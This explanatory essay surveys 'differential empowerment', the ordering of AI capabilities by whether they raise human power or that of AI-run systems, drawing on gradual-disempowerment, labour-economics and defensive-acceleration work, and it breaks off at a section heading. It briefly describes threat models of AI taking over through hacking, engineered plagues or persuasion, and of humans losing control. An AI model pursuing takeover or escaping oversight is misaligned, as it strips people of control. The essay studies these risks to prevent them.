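# Differential empowerment: which AI capabilities give people more power and which take it away

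## What it means for an AI capability to shift power

Differential empowerment is the proposal that developers should first advance the AI capabilities that raise human power faster than they raise the power of AI-run systems. Human power means people's ability, alone or together, to bring about a wide range of outcomes they might want. An AI-run system is an organisation, market or process in which AI makes most of the decisions, whoever formally owns it. For example, a lender is AI-run if AI sets its rates, approves its loans and collects its debts, even if a single family owns all the shares.

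The proposal assumes that capabilities differ enough in their effect on power to be sorted by it. Nobody has published an agreed scheme for doing so. The parts of one are spread across research on catastrophic risk and labour economics, two fields whose writers seldom use the same terms.

### The order in which technologies arrive

The idea comes from differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that governments probably cannot stop a technology with large commercial potential, and that a single breach of a ban on something like self-replicating nanobots could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies develop and, sometimes, in what order. Bostrom therefore wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. For example, vaccines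 and sensors should come before biological weapons, and defences against nanobots before the nanobots themselves. He counted developments that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security.

Bostrom listed superintelligence among the things to promote. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that developing it early could help manage nanotechnology, while developing nanotechnology early would do little to make superintelligence safer.

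Later writers applied the question to AI. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, gave the idea an academic form and named AI as a promising place to use it. They say the approach requires someone to foresee what a technology will do and someone to be able to change when it arrives, and they found both "sometimes viable". Sandberg argues in *Differential Technology Development* that the method works best where a protective technology acts directly on a known danger, as a seat belt does, and worst for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict and usually mix good with bad. This is a problem for applying it to AI, which is arguably the most general-purpose technology.

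One way around the difficulty is to target particular uses of AI rather than the technology as a whole. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, recommends speeding up forecasting and negotiation tools, among others. The market would eventually supply many of them, and a determined funder might bring them forward by only a few months. But when AI improves quickly, a few months can decide whether a protective capability arrives before the danger it is meant to counter. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) add a reason to prefer speeding up over slowing down: one team can accelerate something alone, while a delay fails as soon as any competitor carries on. They also describe a deeper intervention, which is to back a whole approach to building AI because it seems safer. For example, people could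 favour agents built around language models over agents trained end to end, whose workings are harder to inspect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that channelling AI's development may be easier than restricting its capabilities.

The approaches above rank technologies by danger. But a capability can be safe and still move decisions away from people. A tax office run by flawless software, for example, would endanger nobody, but it would leave citizens with fewer officials to argue with. Ranking capabilities by their effect on power requires a different measure, and the term "differential empowerment" came into use without one.

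The term "differential empowerment" appears in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, a list that Raymond Douglas, a researcher on AI's effects on society, posted in May 2025. Douglas (2025) used "Differential Progress / Differential Empowerment" as the heading for a short passage of examples, such as superhuman mediation, that he expected to help people govern better than they do now. He promised "much more to follow" but defined neither term, and the slash leaves it unclear whether he meant them as synonyms. Sandbrink and colleagues had already considered "differential progress" as a name for Bostrom's idea. Douglas puts AI that complements people under a separate heading, and elsewhere in the post he writes of technologies, such as some drugs, that "differentially empower" certain drives within one person. Any definition is therefore a reconstruction, and the best guide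 to what he meant is the paper his list followed up.

### Why institutions have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) is about the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation step by step. It begins with the fact that economies, states and cultures mostly produce things people want, though they do so imperfectly and nothing guarantees that they will continue.

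Two forces keep economies, states and cultures roughly in line with human interests. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to function, which constrains them even when nobody is steering. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so the economy largely consists of people making things for one another. A state needs taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and even a totalitarian government has to staff its security services with people. The limit on culture is cruder, because a belief that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear along with the community.

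AI can remove institutions' dependence on people. Firms that hand decisions to faster and cheaper AI systems outcompete those that keep people in charge, and states face the same pressure from rival states. As institutions need less human work and judgement, strikes and refusals become less effective. People then have less influence over institutions, whether they exert it deliberately or have it simply because their work is needed. Where an institution already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff did.

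People also cannot count on one institution to make up for the failure of another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. Citizens' basic needs are met, but the state no longer depends on their earnings, so they have less influence over it just when they need it most. In the worst case, people permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked.

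The argument rests mostly on a mechanism, with history as support. Its best historical evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar revenue and can ignore citizens because they don't need their taxes. This evidence is only suggestive. Douglas himself lists Norway, which is rich in oil but not a rentier state, among the cases that should be studied. A single good exception would show that dependence on citizens' taxes is not the only thing that keeps a government responsive. Another objection, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that such scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress while human influence declines. If a society in that condition could not sustain AI progress, the process might stall well before its end.

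Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question how to tell beneficial augmentation of people from harmful displacement of their influence. This is the most important gap for anyone who wants to sort capabilities. The question was still open a year later, when *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeated it and called for a formal framework that would clearly define gradual disempowerment, even within the narrower field of military AI.

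### Complements and substitutes

Economists' distinction between complements and substitutes partly explains what it means for an AI capability to shift power. A complement is a capability that makes a person's own contribution more valuable or effective, while a substitute does what the person did, so that their contribution is no longer needed. (Writers on differential technological development use "substitute technologies" in an unrelated sense, to mean safer replacements for risky ones, such as solar power for coal.) The economist Erik Brynjolfsson gives the bulldozer as an example of a complement, because an employer will pay far more for a worker who drives one than for a worker with a shovel. Jet engines made each pilot vastly more productive, and demand for flights grew so much that airlines hired more pilots.

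Automation can reduce workers' power as well as their wages because it weakens their bargaining position. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) draws on the theory of incomplete contracts, which holds that whoever controls an asset essential to production gains a say in decisions as well as a higher income. Skilled knowledge has been that kind of asset for ordinary workers, because an employer cannot remove it from their heads. Once the knowledge is in software, a company can own it, copy it and gather it in one place. A fully automated economy could still share its wealth widely, but the recipients would be in the trap of the paper's title, with nothing to withhold if the owners changed their minds.

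The distinction is not always clear. The Hamilton Project's *Building pro-worker AI* (2026), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, sorts technologies into five categories by their effect on workers. Technologies that create new human tasks clearly raise the value of human skill, and automation clearly does not. Johnson's example of new tasks, in an account from MIT Sloan, is electrical work, where fibre-optic cabling and sensor-driven lighting made buildings more complicated and gave electricians new things to be expert in. The other three categories may or may not raise the value of human skill: tools that make workers better at their present tasks, tools that make machines better at theirs, and tools that let one group take on work that used to need another group's expertise. For example, software that lets a nurse make a diagnosis complements the nurse but may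 well replace the doctor.

Brynjolfsson's own example has the same problem. He praises Amazon for reinventing the bookshop instead of merely installing robot cashiers. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) responds by asking how much bargaining power Amazon's subcontracted workers have, and calls the whole distinction vague and under-tested. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't refute the idea. "Complement" describes a relation between a tool and a particular person, so a claim that some capability complements humans needs to specify which humans. It may also need to specify when. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise through the early stages of automation and collapse before the last tasks are automated, so workers who judged by their pay would be reassured until quite late.

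### Capability, application and access

A good deal of confusion comes from using the word "capability" for three separate things: what a model can do (the capability), what someone uses it for (the application) and who may use it (access). Separating them helps with questions of power. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes methods and capabilities from the products that people build on them, and both from adoption. In the slides for his *AI as Normal Technology*, a large language model belongs to the first stage, an AI code editor to the second, and individuals making their own simple apps to the third.

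An AI that can find flaws in software could help a volunteer who maintains a free program repair the code before anyone attacks it, but it could also help a criminal choose a target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives flaw-finding tools as an example of defensive AI that may also speed up offence. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a key question about such dual-use capabilities is whether the defensive applications can be in place before the harmful ones spread. The balance of power also depends on who has access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) sets out "differential access" for cyber defenders, with approaches that range from promoting access, through managing it, to denying it by default. A developer could therefore change who gains the advantage without changing the model's abilities, for example by giving maintainers the tool six months before everyone else.

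### Absolute and relative power

A capability can increase a person's absolute power while reducing their relative power. Suppose we could measure how much a shopkeeper is able to bring about, and that the shopkeeper and an AI-run firm across the road both score 10. New AI tools then raise the shopkeeper to 15 and the firm to 40. The shopkeeper can do 50% more than before, but their share of the combined total has fallen from 50% (10 of 20) to 27% (15 of 55). These figures are invented, and it is hard to say whether any formal measure could supply real ones.

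Which number matters depends on what the shopkeeper wants. For doing the accounts or learning Portuguese, 15 is better than 10 and the firm is irrelevant. When the shopkeeper competes with the firm for a lease or a hearing at the town council, the shopkeeper is at a disadvantage, with 15 against the firm's 40.

In 2002, Bostrom distinguished between a group owning a shrinking fraction of all resources and a group owning less and less in absolute terms until it dies out. He thought that if courts enforced property rights almost perfectly, those who lost the competition would lose only in relative terms. Kulveit and colleagues describe how a relative loss could become an absolute one. AI-driven businesses bid for land, energy and raw materials, which raises the prices of basic goods until people with more money than their parents cannot afford necessities. In the example, the firm uses its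 40 to push up rents until the shopkeeper falls from 15 to 8. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether property rights would hold when most economic activity no longer involves their human owners. Douglas expects that by default they would not, and criticizes many economic models for assuming they will.

Differential empowerment compares rates, so it measures relative power. This makes it a stricter test than whether a tool helps people, but a poor target on its own. A rule that cut the shopkeeper to 9 and the firm to 5 would raise the shopkeeper's share to 64% but leave both able to do less.

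### Four questions for sorting a capability

The forum essay *Human empowerment in an AI society* comes closest to an existing checklist. It names conditions under which ordinary processes such as competition and centralisation start to strip people of influence, including irreversibility, control by others, unequal power and a lack of human involvement. Its author warns that the links between processes and conditions rest largely on intuition. Together with the economists' work and the work on gradual disempowerment, the essay suggests four questions to ask about any capability, though no single author proposes them as a set. To show how the questions work, we can use an invented case in which a tenant with a leaking roof uses an AI system that drafts her letters and argues her claim.

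1. Who directs it? Delegating is not the trouble in itself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines disempowerment in people's real use of language models, treats deference to AI as harmless unless it has further effects, such as a distorted view of reality or value judgements that are not authentically the user's own. People delegate constantly, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes, while keeping ways to alter the objectives and the rules. So it matters little whether the tenant writes each letter. It matters a great deal whether she can tell the system to settle when it is set up to fight.

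2. Does it still need the person? Brynjolfsson's bargaining power and the silent constraint on institutions in the gradual disempowerment argument both depend on this. The system needs the tenant's account of the leak and her decision to press the claim. It does not need the housing adviser who used to write such letters, so the answer differs between two people on the same side of the dispute.

3. Who else gains it? The landlord can buy the same system and run it across four thousand flats. Forethought gives a related warning about tools for coordination, some of which could help small cliques take power and keep it. The rival need not be a machine, either: *Who's in Charge?* expects people to compete with human-AI teams before they compete directly with autonomous agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction.

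4. Could the person manage if someone withdrew it? The provider might raise its price or close. Dependence alone does not amount to disempowerment, on the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*; for the loss to be permanent, people must lose their influence and also every realistic means of getting it back. If the tenant can return to the local advice centre, she has lost a convenience. If the centre shut because everybody had switched to the AI system, she may have lost her case, and nothing she did alone could have kept it open.

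The answers can conflict. The tenant may have full control of her system while her landlord gains more from it than she does, and nobody has yet proposed how much control would make up for the landlord's larger gain.

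## The case for advancing tools for reasoning, bargaining and government first

Some of the people most worried about gradual disempowerment want to use AI to prevent it. They think developers should start with tools that help people work out what is true, reach agreements and run their institutions. Douglas makes this argument in his project list, saying he wants people to use AI's greater capabilities "to manage civilization in a way that exceeds our current abilities".

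In a later post, *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, Douglas argues that "basically nobody actually wants the world to end", so if people end it themselves, it will be because they were not good enough at solving collective action problems, steering institutions and working out what is true. Above some level of skill at these things, perhaps a very high one, humanity could remove most of the risk it poses to itself. As AI becomes more dangerous, it also makes large improvements in these skills possible. Douglas concludes that improving them may deserve higher priority than technical alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

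One commenter compared this hope with the internet, which someone in 1980 might have expected to transform coordination but which in practice was "not great at this". Douglas replied that the average head of a leading AI lab is at least somewhat worried about causing extinction, and that much depends on informing a few powerful decision-makers, which is easier than changing everyone's habits. He may be right about safety, but his reply doesn't show that people in general would gain power, because better-informed leaders could avoid a catastrophe and still leave everyone else with no more say than before. Douglas seems to see this problem, since elsewhere in the thread he suspects that the best version of his plan would give people direct influence as well as aids to reasoning.

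Better reasoning and bargaining help people steer institutions, but they don't make a government need its citizens' work or taxes. The case for advancing these tools first is therefore strongest if people use them early, while institutions still depend on citizens, to set up rules that will hold later.

### Douglas's seven capabilities

Douglas lists seven capabilities but does not explain how they would work. Other writers have described tools that fit most of them, though matching those tools to his list is an inference.

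An AI mediator is useful only if both sides trust it, and most AI systems belong to a company with interests of its own. Provable neutrality could address this. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes that a trusted third party run the mediator when little is at stake. When the stakes are high, the mediator would have open code and cryptographic security, and ideally the parties could verify that the hardware is running that code. People could then let the system make a judgement without giving power to its owner. But such a proof shows only that the program ran unaltered, not that it treats tenants and landlords fairly, and Forethought concedes that nobody can yet reach the level of fairness that the full version needs.

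Superhuman mediation, bargaining and arbitration would help people reach better deals. Vaintrob said in a podcast interview that negotiators often limit the number of parties because every new proposal takes so much work. An AI representative is a system that advises one person and acts in that person's interests. If each party had one, the representatives could try a huge number of proposals and bring back the best one for approval. Parties now left out because they would complicate the talks could then take part.

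*Gradual paths to collective flourishing* (2026), which *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author Nora Ammann wrote with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, proposes a strategy based on making bargaining easier. Many deals that would benefit everyone never happen because finding partners, checking facts and enforcing terms takes more time and money than the deal is worth. If AI made these steps easier, people could form coalitions large enough to protect themselves from both a would-be dictator and destructive competition. Ammann admits that bargaining tends to preserve whatever inequality it starts with. In her example, Alice starts with 2 units of resources, Bob starts with 1, and both double every year, so Bob always has what Alice had a year earlier. Bob's absolute power grows enormously, but his share of the total stays at one third, and Alice can outbid him whenever they want the same house.

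Privacy-preserving disclosure means proving something about a secret without revealing it. In an example from the Vaintrob interview, someone wants to sell a story to a journalist who won't pay before seeing it, but the seller can't reveal it before being paid. An AI system that both trust could read the story and tell the journalist whether it is worth the price. Its operators would then reset it so that it keeps no memory of the story. Two governments could use the same method to confirm that neither is using a data centre for something they have agreed to ban, without revealing what they do there. This matters for human power because people may want agreements to slow AI down, and such agreements are hard to reach when nobody can check compliance.

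AI that can synthesise enormous amounts of information would help citizens check on institutions. Forethought proposes that an oversight body use an AI system to compare an agency's internal records with its public statements and flag mismatches, inside a secure environment where no human sees the full data. Its example of the harm poor oversight can do is the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. Public inquiries can uncover such failures, but they are slow and expensive. An agency could still falsify the records it gives the AI system, which is considerably harder to catch. Forethought's *Design sketches: tools for strategic awareness* (2026) proposes using the same ability to produce forecasts that are as good as those of the best human forecasters and as easy to get as a web search.

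Automated research has a weaker link to human power. Forethought is mainly interested in research on AI safety, where early automation might turn an impossible task into a matter of buying enough computing power. This could save people from losing control of everything. It would also replace the researchers, and those who remained would have to judge results they had not produced.

Human augmentation is a broad term, and Douglas doesn't narrow it down. The "guardian angels" in Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) are a modest form of it, programs that warn people who are about to do something they might regret. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, goes much further in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). He wants brain-computer interfaces to connect people to AI more and more closely, until superintelligence is a combination of the two. People who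 get a warning still make the decision themselves, but if they were connected closely enough to an AI, it might be hard to tell whether they or the AI had decided.

The last entry is mechanisms for collective decisions. Forethought sketches a system that privately interviews between 3 and 300 people, maps where they agree and disagree, and revises a proposal until it has broad support. Forethought cites the Habermas Machine, a 2024 AI mediator, as an early version that participants found useful. Such a system would let a group act together even if it is too large for a meeting.

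Buterin's deep funding mechanism distributes money among projects that benefit the public. People judge large quantities badly. In a well-known study, participants offered roughly $80 to save birds whether the number of birds was 2,000 or 200,000. Buterin therefore asks jurors smaller questions, such as which of two programs contributed more to a third. Each juror answers a random sample, competing AI models estimate all the other answers, and the mechanism gives most weight to the models that best match the jurors. A few careful human judgements can then direct a large budget. The jurors have real power, but it is limited because somebody else chooses them and decides what they compare.

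### Forethought's tools

In March 2025, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, writing for Forethought, sorted promising AI applications into three clusters by how they help with existential risk. Epistemic applications, such as forecasting and fact-checking, help people see problems coming. Coordination applications, such as negotiation and treaty verification, help them agree on a response. Risk-targeted applications, such as screening for dangerous viruses, carry out the response. Vaintrob calls this last cluster "sort of a cop-out" because it includes any work on a specific risk that AI could speed up.

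The clusters overlap heavily with Douglas's list, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt chose them to reduce risk. They include virus screening, for example, which can save millions of lives without changing who holds power. Their list can therefore guide differential empowerment only where reducing risk also increases human power. Forethought suggested that around 30% of people working on existential risk should already focus on the kinds of applications they list, and that more than half might do so later.

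Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also distinguish applications from paradigms, which are whole approaches to building AI. A negotiation tool is an application, and its developers can build it on whatever model exists. A paradigm affects everything that people later build on it. For example, they suggest that an approach that kept better track of its data sources would make it easier to build tools for tracing the origin of a claim. Choosing a paradigm could have longer-lasting effects, but they concentrate on applications because some paradigms may win whatever anyone does, competing with rich developers is expensive, and advancing a paradigm may speed up AI in general more than advancing one application would.

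Early in 2026, Forethought developed this idea in a series of designs for nineteen possible tools, from software that highlights misleading rhetoric to systems that introduce people who would benefit from working together. One of the most detailed designs is for an automated arbitrator. Suppose our earlier tenant with the leaking roof has a lease that sends disputes to this arbitrator.

1. When the parties sign the lease, the system extracts its main terms and asks both of them to confirm its reading. It can also point out terms that a court might not enforce.
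2. When the tenant makes a claim, the system collects repair requests, payment records and messages. It interviews both sides and accepts further evidence.
3. It models how legal precedent, ordinary morality and each party would view the case, and simulates a debate where reasonable views conflict.
4. It issues a judgement with detailed reasons and citations. If the parties have put money in escrow, the payment follows automatically, with a small penalty for anyone whose evidence is very probably fraudulent.
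5. Either side can pay a small fee for a deeper automated review or a larger one for human auditors, and can finally go to court.

The tenant gains because a claim that was too expensive to pursue is now cheap. Forethought identifies two serious obstacles. AI systems do not yet handle conflicting evidence about physical events well, so a dispute over whether the roof leaked in March is harder than one over a digital transaction. Courts would also have to recognise the ruling, unless the contract can enforce itself. Under this design, a landlord with four thousand flats would still have an advantage, because it can afford every appeal and probably writes the lease, including the clause that names the arbitrator. One of Forethought's proposed pilots would run the system alongside human arbitrators, whose rulings would stand. That would be a good test if somebody also recorded whether the richer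 party won more often.

### Why the order of arrival matters

The case for speeding up protective tools depends on whether they arrive before the dangers they address. Suppose a model able to help an amateur make a dangerous virus is due in month 15, and an AI tool for screening orders of synthetic DNA is due in month 18. For three months, the world would face that danger without the screening tool. If a funder speeds up the tool by four months, it arrives in month 14, a month before the model.

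Gaining the same four months would help less with a tool due at a different time. A tool due in month 24 would arrive in month 20, still five months late, and a tool due in month 12 would have arrived in time anyway. The best targets are tools that would otherwise arrive slightly too late. Nobody knows the real dates, so funders have to guess which tools those are. Forethought thinks funders have more room to speed up tools that are unprofitable or hard to envision, perhaps by many months or even years. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that market forces might cancel some of the gain, but don't think this rules out the plan.

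A tool must also be in use before it protects anyone. If laboratories take two months to install the screening system, it starts working in month 16, a month too late despite the speed-up. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that this delay will become more important. Once AI does most of the development work, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build good tools quickly, and the hard part will be getting people to trust the right ones. People may also keep using early tools after better ones appear, which is a reason to release a good tool early but also makes a bad early tool more harmful.

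The argument for advancing these tools first fits sudden dangers better than gradual disempowerment. Speeding up a tool by four months could make it available before a dangerous model is released, but citizens lose influence over the state gradually, so there is no single date the tools need to precede. Their benefit depends on how much influence people still have when the tools become useful, and a four-month speed-up might help a little.

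### Defensive acceleration

Buterin proposes a related approach called d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He favours technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, without giving more power to a central authority. He believes these conditions support each other because free societies can protect themselves when defence is easy. If defence is hard, he expects people to fight until the strongest party rules.

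He illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Pocket air testers detect a new virus from one breath, and most buildings already filter their air. About 60% of people follow a simple protocol, wearing a mask when the tester beeps and staying home if they test positive. That is enough to end the outbreak, which might otherwise have been five times worse than Covid, without anyone having to order a lockdown or trust a ministry to be right.

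Buterin distrusts central control because the authority may itself be the source of danger or error. He points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. Forethought is more concerned with whether a tool reduces existential risk. For example, it lists AI systems that enforce treaties among its promising applications. Such a system might prevent a war, but Buterin would probably object to it if one international body controlled it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt deal only with AI, whereas Buterin also includes vaccines, solar panels and air filters.

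Buterin describes the goal as empowerment, meaning freedom from interference together with the knowledge and resources to shape one's own life. Most of his technologies serve the freedom from interference. He lists hacking, an engineered plague and persuasion as ways AI might take over the world, and offers a defence against each. Gradual disempowerment can happen without any of these. A bank that stops employing people has not attacked them, and air filters that protect against a plague do not help its former staff. His collective decision tools are more relevant here because they give people a way to act on a problem that has no attacker. In a 2026 conversation, Buterin, Dew and Pande discussed "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that provide safety and coordination without removing individual freedom. This idea comes closer to a standard based on power.

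### Speeding up good tools or slowing down dangerous ones

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer speeding up useful tools to slowing dangerous technologies, because one team can do it alone and because they consider it more cooperative. Almost nobody objects to better forecasts, so people who disagree about AI can work on them together. Slowing a technology means opposing the people who are building it and leaving those who would have benefited worse off. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt still want some effort to go into slowing dangerous developments, but think this work is less promising and less neglected. Buterin argues that restraint is unstable, because whoever finds a plausible way to cheat gets ahead. He acknowledges that it has sometimes worked, as nuclear non-proliferation has so far.

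In the DNA example, delaying the dangerous model works just as well as speeding up the screening system. If the model arrives four months late, in month 19, the screening system is ready a month before it. The choice therefore depends on which one people can achieve. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI's development, wants to postpone superintelligence until 2040 so that the world can prepare.

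Buterin has moved some way towards this position. The criticism of his first essay that he found most compelling was that if general AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there is not enough time to build all the good things, so people must also slow the bad ones. He now supports legal liability for harm done with AI. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years, to give people time to build the defences. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three major international bodies signed a new authorisation each week. Each authorisation would cover every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own army. He calls these measures temporary stopgaps, because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what needs a supercomputer today.

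Work on any AI tool risks speeding up AI as a whole. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that the effect depends on the tool. Negotiation software has little to do with the research that makes AI more capable. It could attract more investment to AI, but it could also draw talented people away from other AI work, and they expect the net effect on timing to be very small. Automated research is riskier because progress in automating one field may help to automate others. For such tools, they would weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against the preparation time everyone loses if AI as a whole advances faster. They accept that people will reach different answers if they disagree about how harmful faster AI progress would be.

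The DNA example shows roughly how much spillover the plan can tolerate. Speeding up the screening tool by four months puts it one month ahead of the danger. If the same work brings the dangerous model forward by two weeks, the tool still arrives first. If it brings the model forward by six weeks, the danger again comes first, by two weeks rather than three months, and the world has six weeks less to prepare for everything else. By this reasoning, tools for private disclosure are safer to accelerate than automated research. Superhuman mediation is harder to judge, because it may need advances in reasoning and planning that would also improve almost every other AI system.

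## The case for AI that assists people instead of acting in their place

Some economists would protect people's power by keeping them needed at work, rather than starting with tools for bargaining and government. They want developers to build AI that makes workers more valuable and leaves part of the job to them. Some AI researchers also prefer AI that assists people, but because they fear losing control of systems that act on their own. They would limit AI's autonomy.

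### Why the economists want people to stay indispensable

Brynjolfsson warns that AI could take power from people by leaving them in a "Turing trap", living on an income that the owners of AI can withdraw. He also thinks that replacing people produces less wealth than assisting them. He imagines that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, automated every job in Greece 3,500 years ago, from herding sheep to repairing carts. The Greeks would have had endless leisure and free clay pots, but nothing like modern health or living standards. Most of the value that economies have created since then came from goods that didn't exist at the time, and producing them took new kinds of work. Median hourly pay has risen more than tenfold since 1820.

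*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) argues that pay depends on expertise that is both necessary and scarce. American school crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days, while a controller needs years of training. The paper calls a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human expertise more valuable, which is a harder test than making work easier.

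They illustrate the test with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, who earn a median of $79,000 in the United States. The Automator watches through a camera on a hard hat and tells an untrained person which screw to turn. Airlines might hire more people for this work but would have no reason to pay them a mechanic's wage. The Assistant suggests tests and fills in the paperwork while a trained mechanic makes the decisions. It makes mechanics better at their jobs, though it may hurt veterans by letting novices do work that used to take long experience. Liftoff trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Hardly anyone does that work yet, so the mechanics it trains don't displace other workers.

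### The task model

Acemoglu and his co-authors treat a job as a bundle of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which reduces the demand for labour. It also makes the product cheaper, so customers may buy more of it, which would raise the demand for the tasks people still do. Separately, technology can create tasks that nobody did before.

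A simplified example shows how these effects combine. Suppose a product requires ten tasks, each task receives a tenth of the firm's revenue, and people do eight of them. If revenue is $100 million, workers receive $80 million. AI then takes over two of their tasks, so their pay falls to $60 million if revenue stays the same. But the product gets cheaper and sales grow until revenue reaches $120 million, which brings pay back to $72 million. Revenue would have to reach about $133 million to restore the original $80 million.

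Now suppose the firm improves the product in a way that creates two new tasks for people. Workers do eight of the twelve tasks and earn two-thirds of the $120 million in revenue, or $80 million. They have their old income back, but their share of revenue has fallen from 80% to 67%.

The history of labour's share of the value produced fits this picture fairly well. In American manufacturing, that share fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016, a period of heavy automation. But across the American economy, labour's share rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, although factories were automating then too. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute that rise mostly to new tasks. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had a speciality that did not exist in 1940.

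New tasks do not necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones. British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century, and the better jobs that eventually raised wages were in railways, offices and new industries. After 1980, automation in the United States mainly displaced factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work was for professionals and managers and often required a degree.

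The argument's main weakness is that new tasks may not keep appearing. In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham discusses a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which the outcome depends on how complex tasks can become. If there is no limit, people always have something left to do, but if human tasks have a maximum complexity, AI eventually reaches it and wages collapse. She also quotes an argument by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner that new jobs only recombine old mental steps. For example, writing prompts for AI was a new job, but it consisted of reading, judging and deciding whether to try again. If AI can do each of those steps, new jobs built from them won't protect workers from being replaced.

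Past machines could not read or judge, so the record since 1940 is weak evidence about machines that can. Acemoglu and his co-authors avoid much of this problem because they doubt that AI will soon be able to do nearly all human work. AI's progress during 2026 has made that doubt harder to defend.

### The last human step

An invented example shows why partial automation can be so good for a worker and full automation so bad. Suppose a product takes ten steps of one hour each and sells for $300. A worker who does every step makes one product in ten hours, so each hour brings in $30. If AI takes over nine steps at almost no cost, the worker can make ten products in those ten hours. Competition will probably lower the price, but an hour of work still brings in more than before as long as the product sells for over $30. The worker also has more power, because the nine automated steps are worthless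 without the tenth. A ten-hour strike now stops the firm from making ten products instead of one.

Then AI learns to do the tenth step at a cost of *c*, and nobody will pay a person more than *c* for the same work. If *c* is $2, the worker can earn at most $2 for that hour, and if the worker strikes, the firm can use AI instead for $2 a product. The worker would have had little warning, because every earlier advance raised output, and the ninth raised it most, from five products in ten hours to ten.

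Workers could also lose out before AI can do the tenth step. If customers buy only three times as many products, the firm needs 30% of the hours it used to, and the workers it no longer needs will compete for the jobs that remain. And if anyone can learn the last step in an afternoon, the remaining workers are in the same position as the mechanics who take orders from the Automator.

Which step AI takes over also matters. Acemoglu and his co-authors describe a Chinese delivery platform whose couriers have to phone customers to get into locked buildings. Couriers with impaired hearing completed fewer orders and got worse reviews. In 2024 the platform gave them a chatbot that converts between speech and text, which took over the one step they could not do well and left them the work they were good at. They caught up with other couriers on reviews and overtook them on performance, because they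 tended to have more experience.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found something like the nine-step stage in software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and manage code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone and return the finished code. The table shows the combined effect of all three.

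| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with further effort, such as reviewing code. Suppose an earlier stage multiplies its output by *A* and nobody puts more effort into the next one. Output at the next stage is then multiplied by:

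[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *θ* measures how heavily the stage depends on what the earlier stage produced. *ρ* depends on how easily extra code can make up for missing effort, and their estimate of that implies *ρ* is −3. If *θ* is 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, tripling the code raises the next stage's output by 24%, and an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

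This supports the economists' claim that people can remain necessary while AI does most of the work. It doesn't show that the developers gained power, because the study did not measure their pay or their influence over employers. Human review may not explain the whole gap either. The number of new apps rose, but their total use in the first three months did not, so some of the extra software may have been poor or hard to find. The model's 26% limit applies only while people do the later stages, and it disappears once AI's work no longer needs review at any stage.

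### Why firms automate the steps that give workers power

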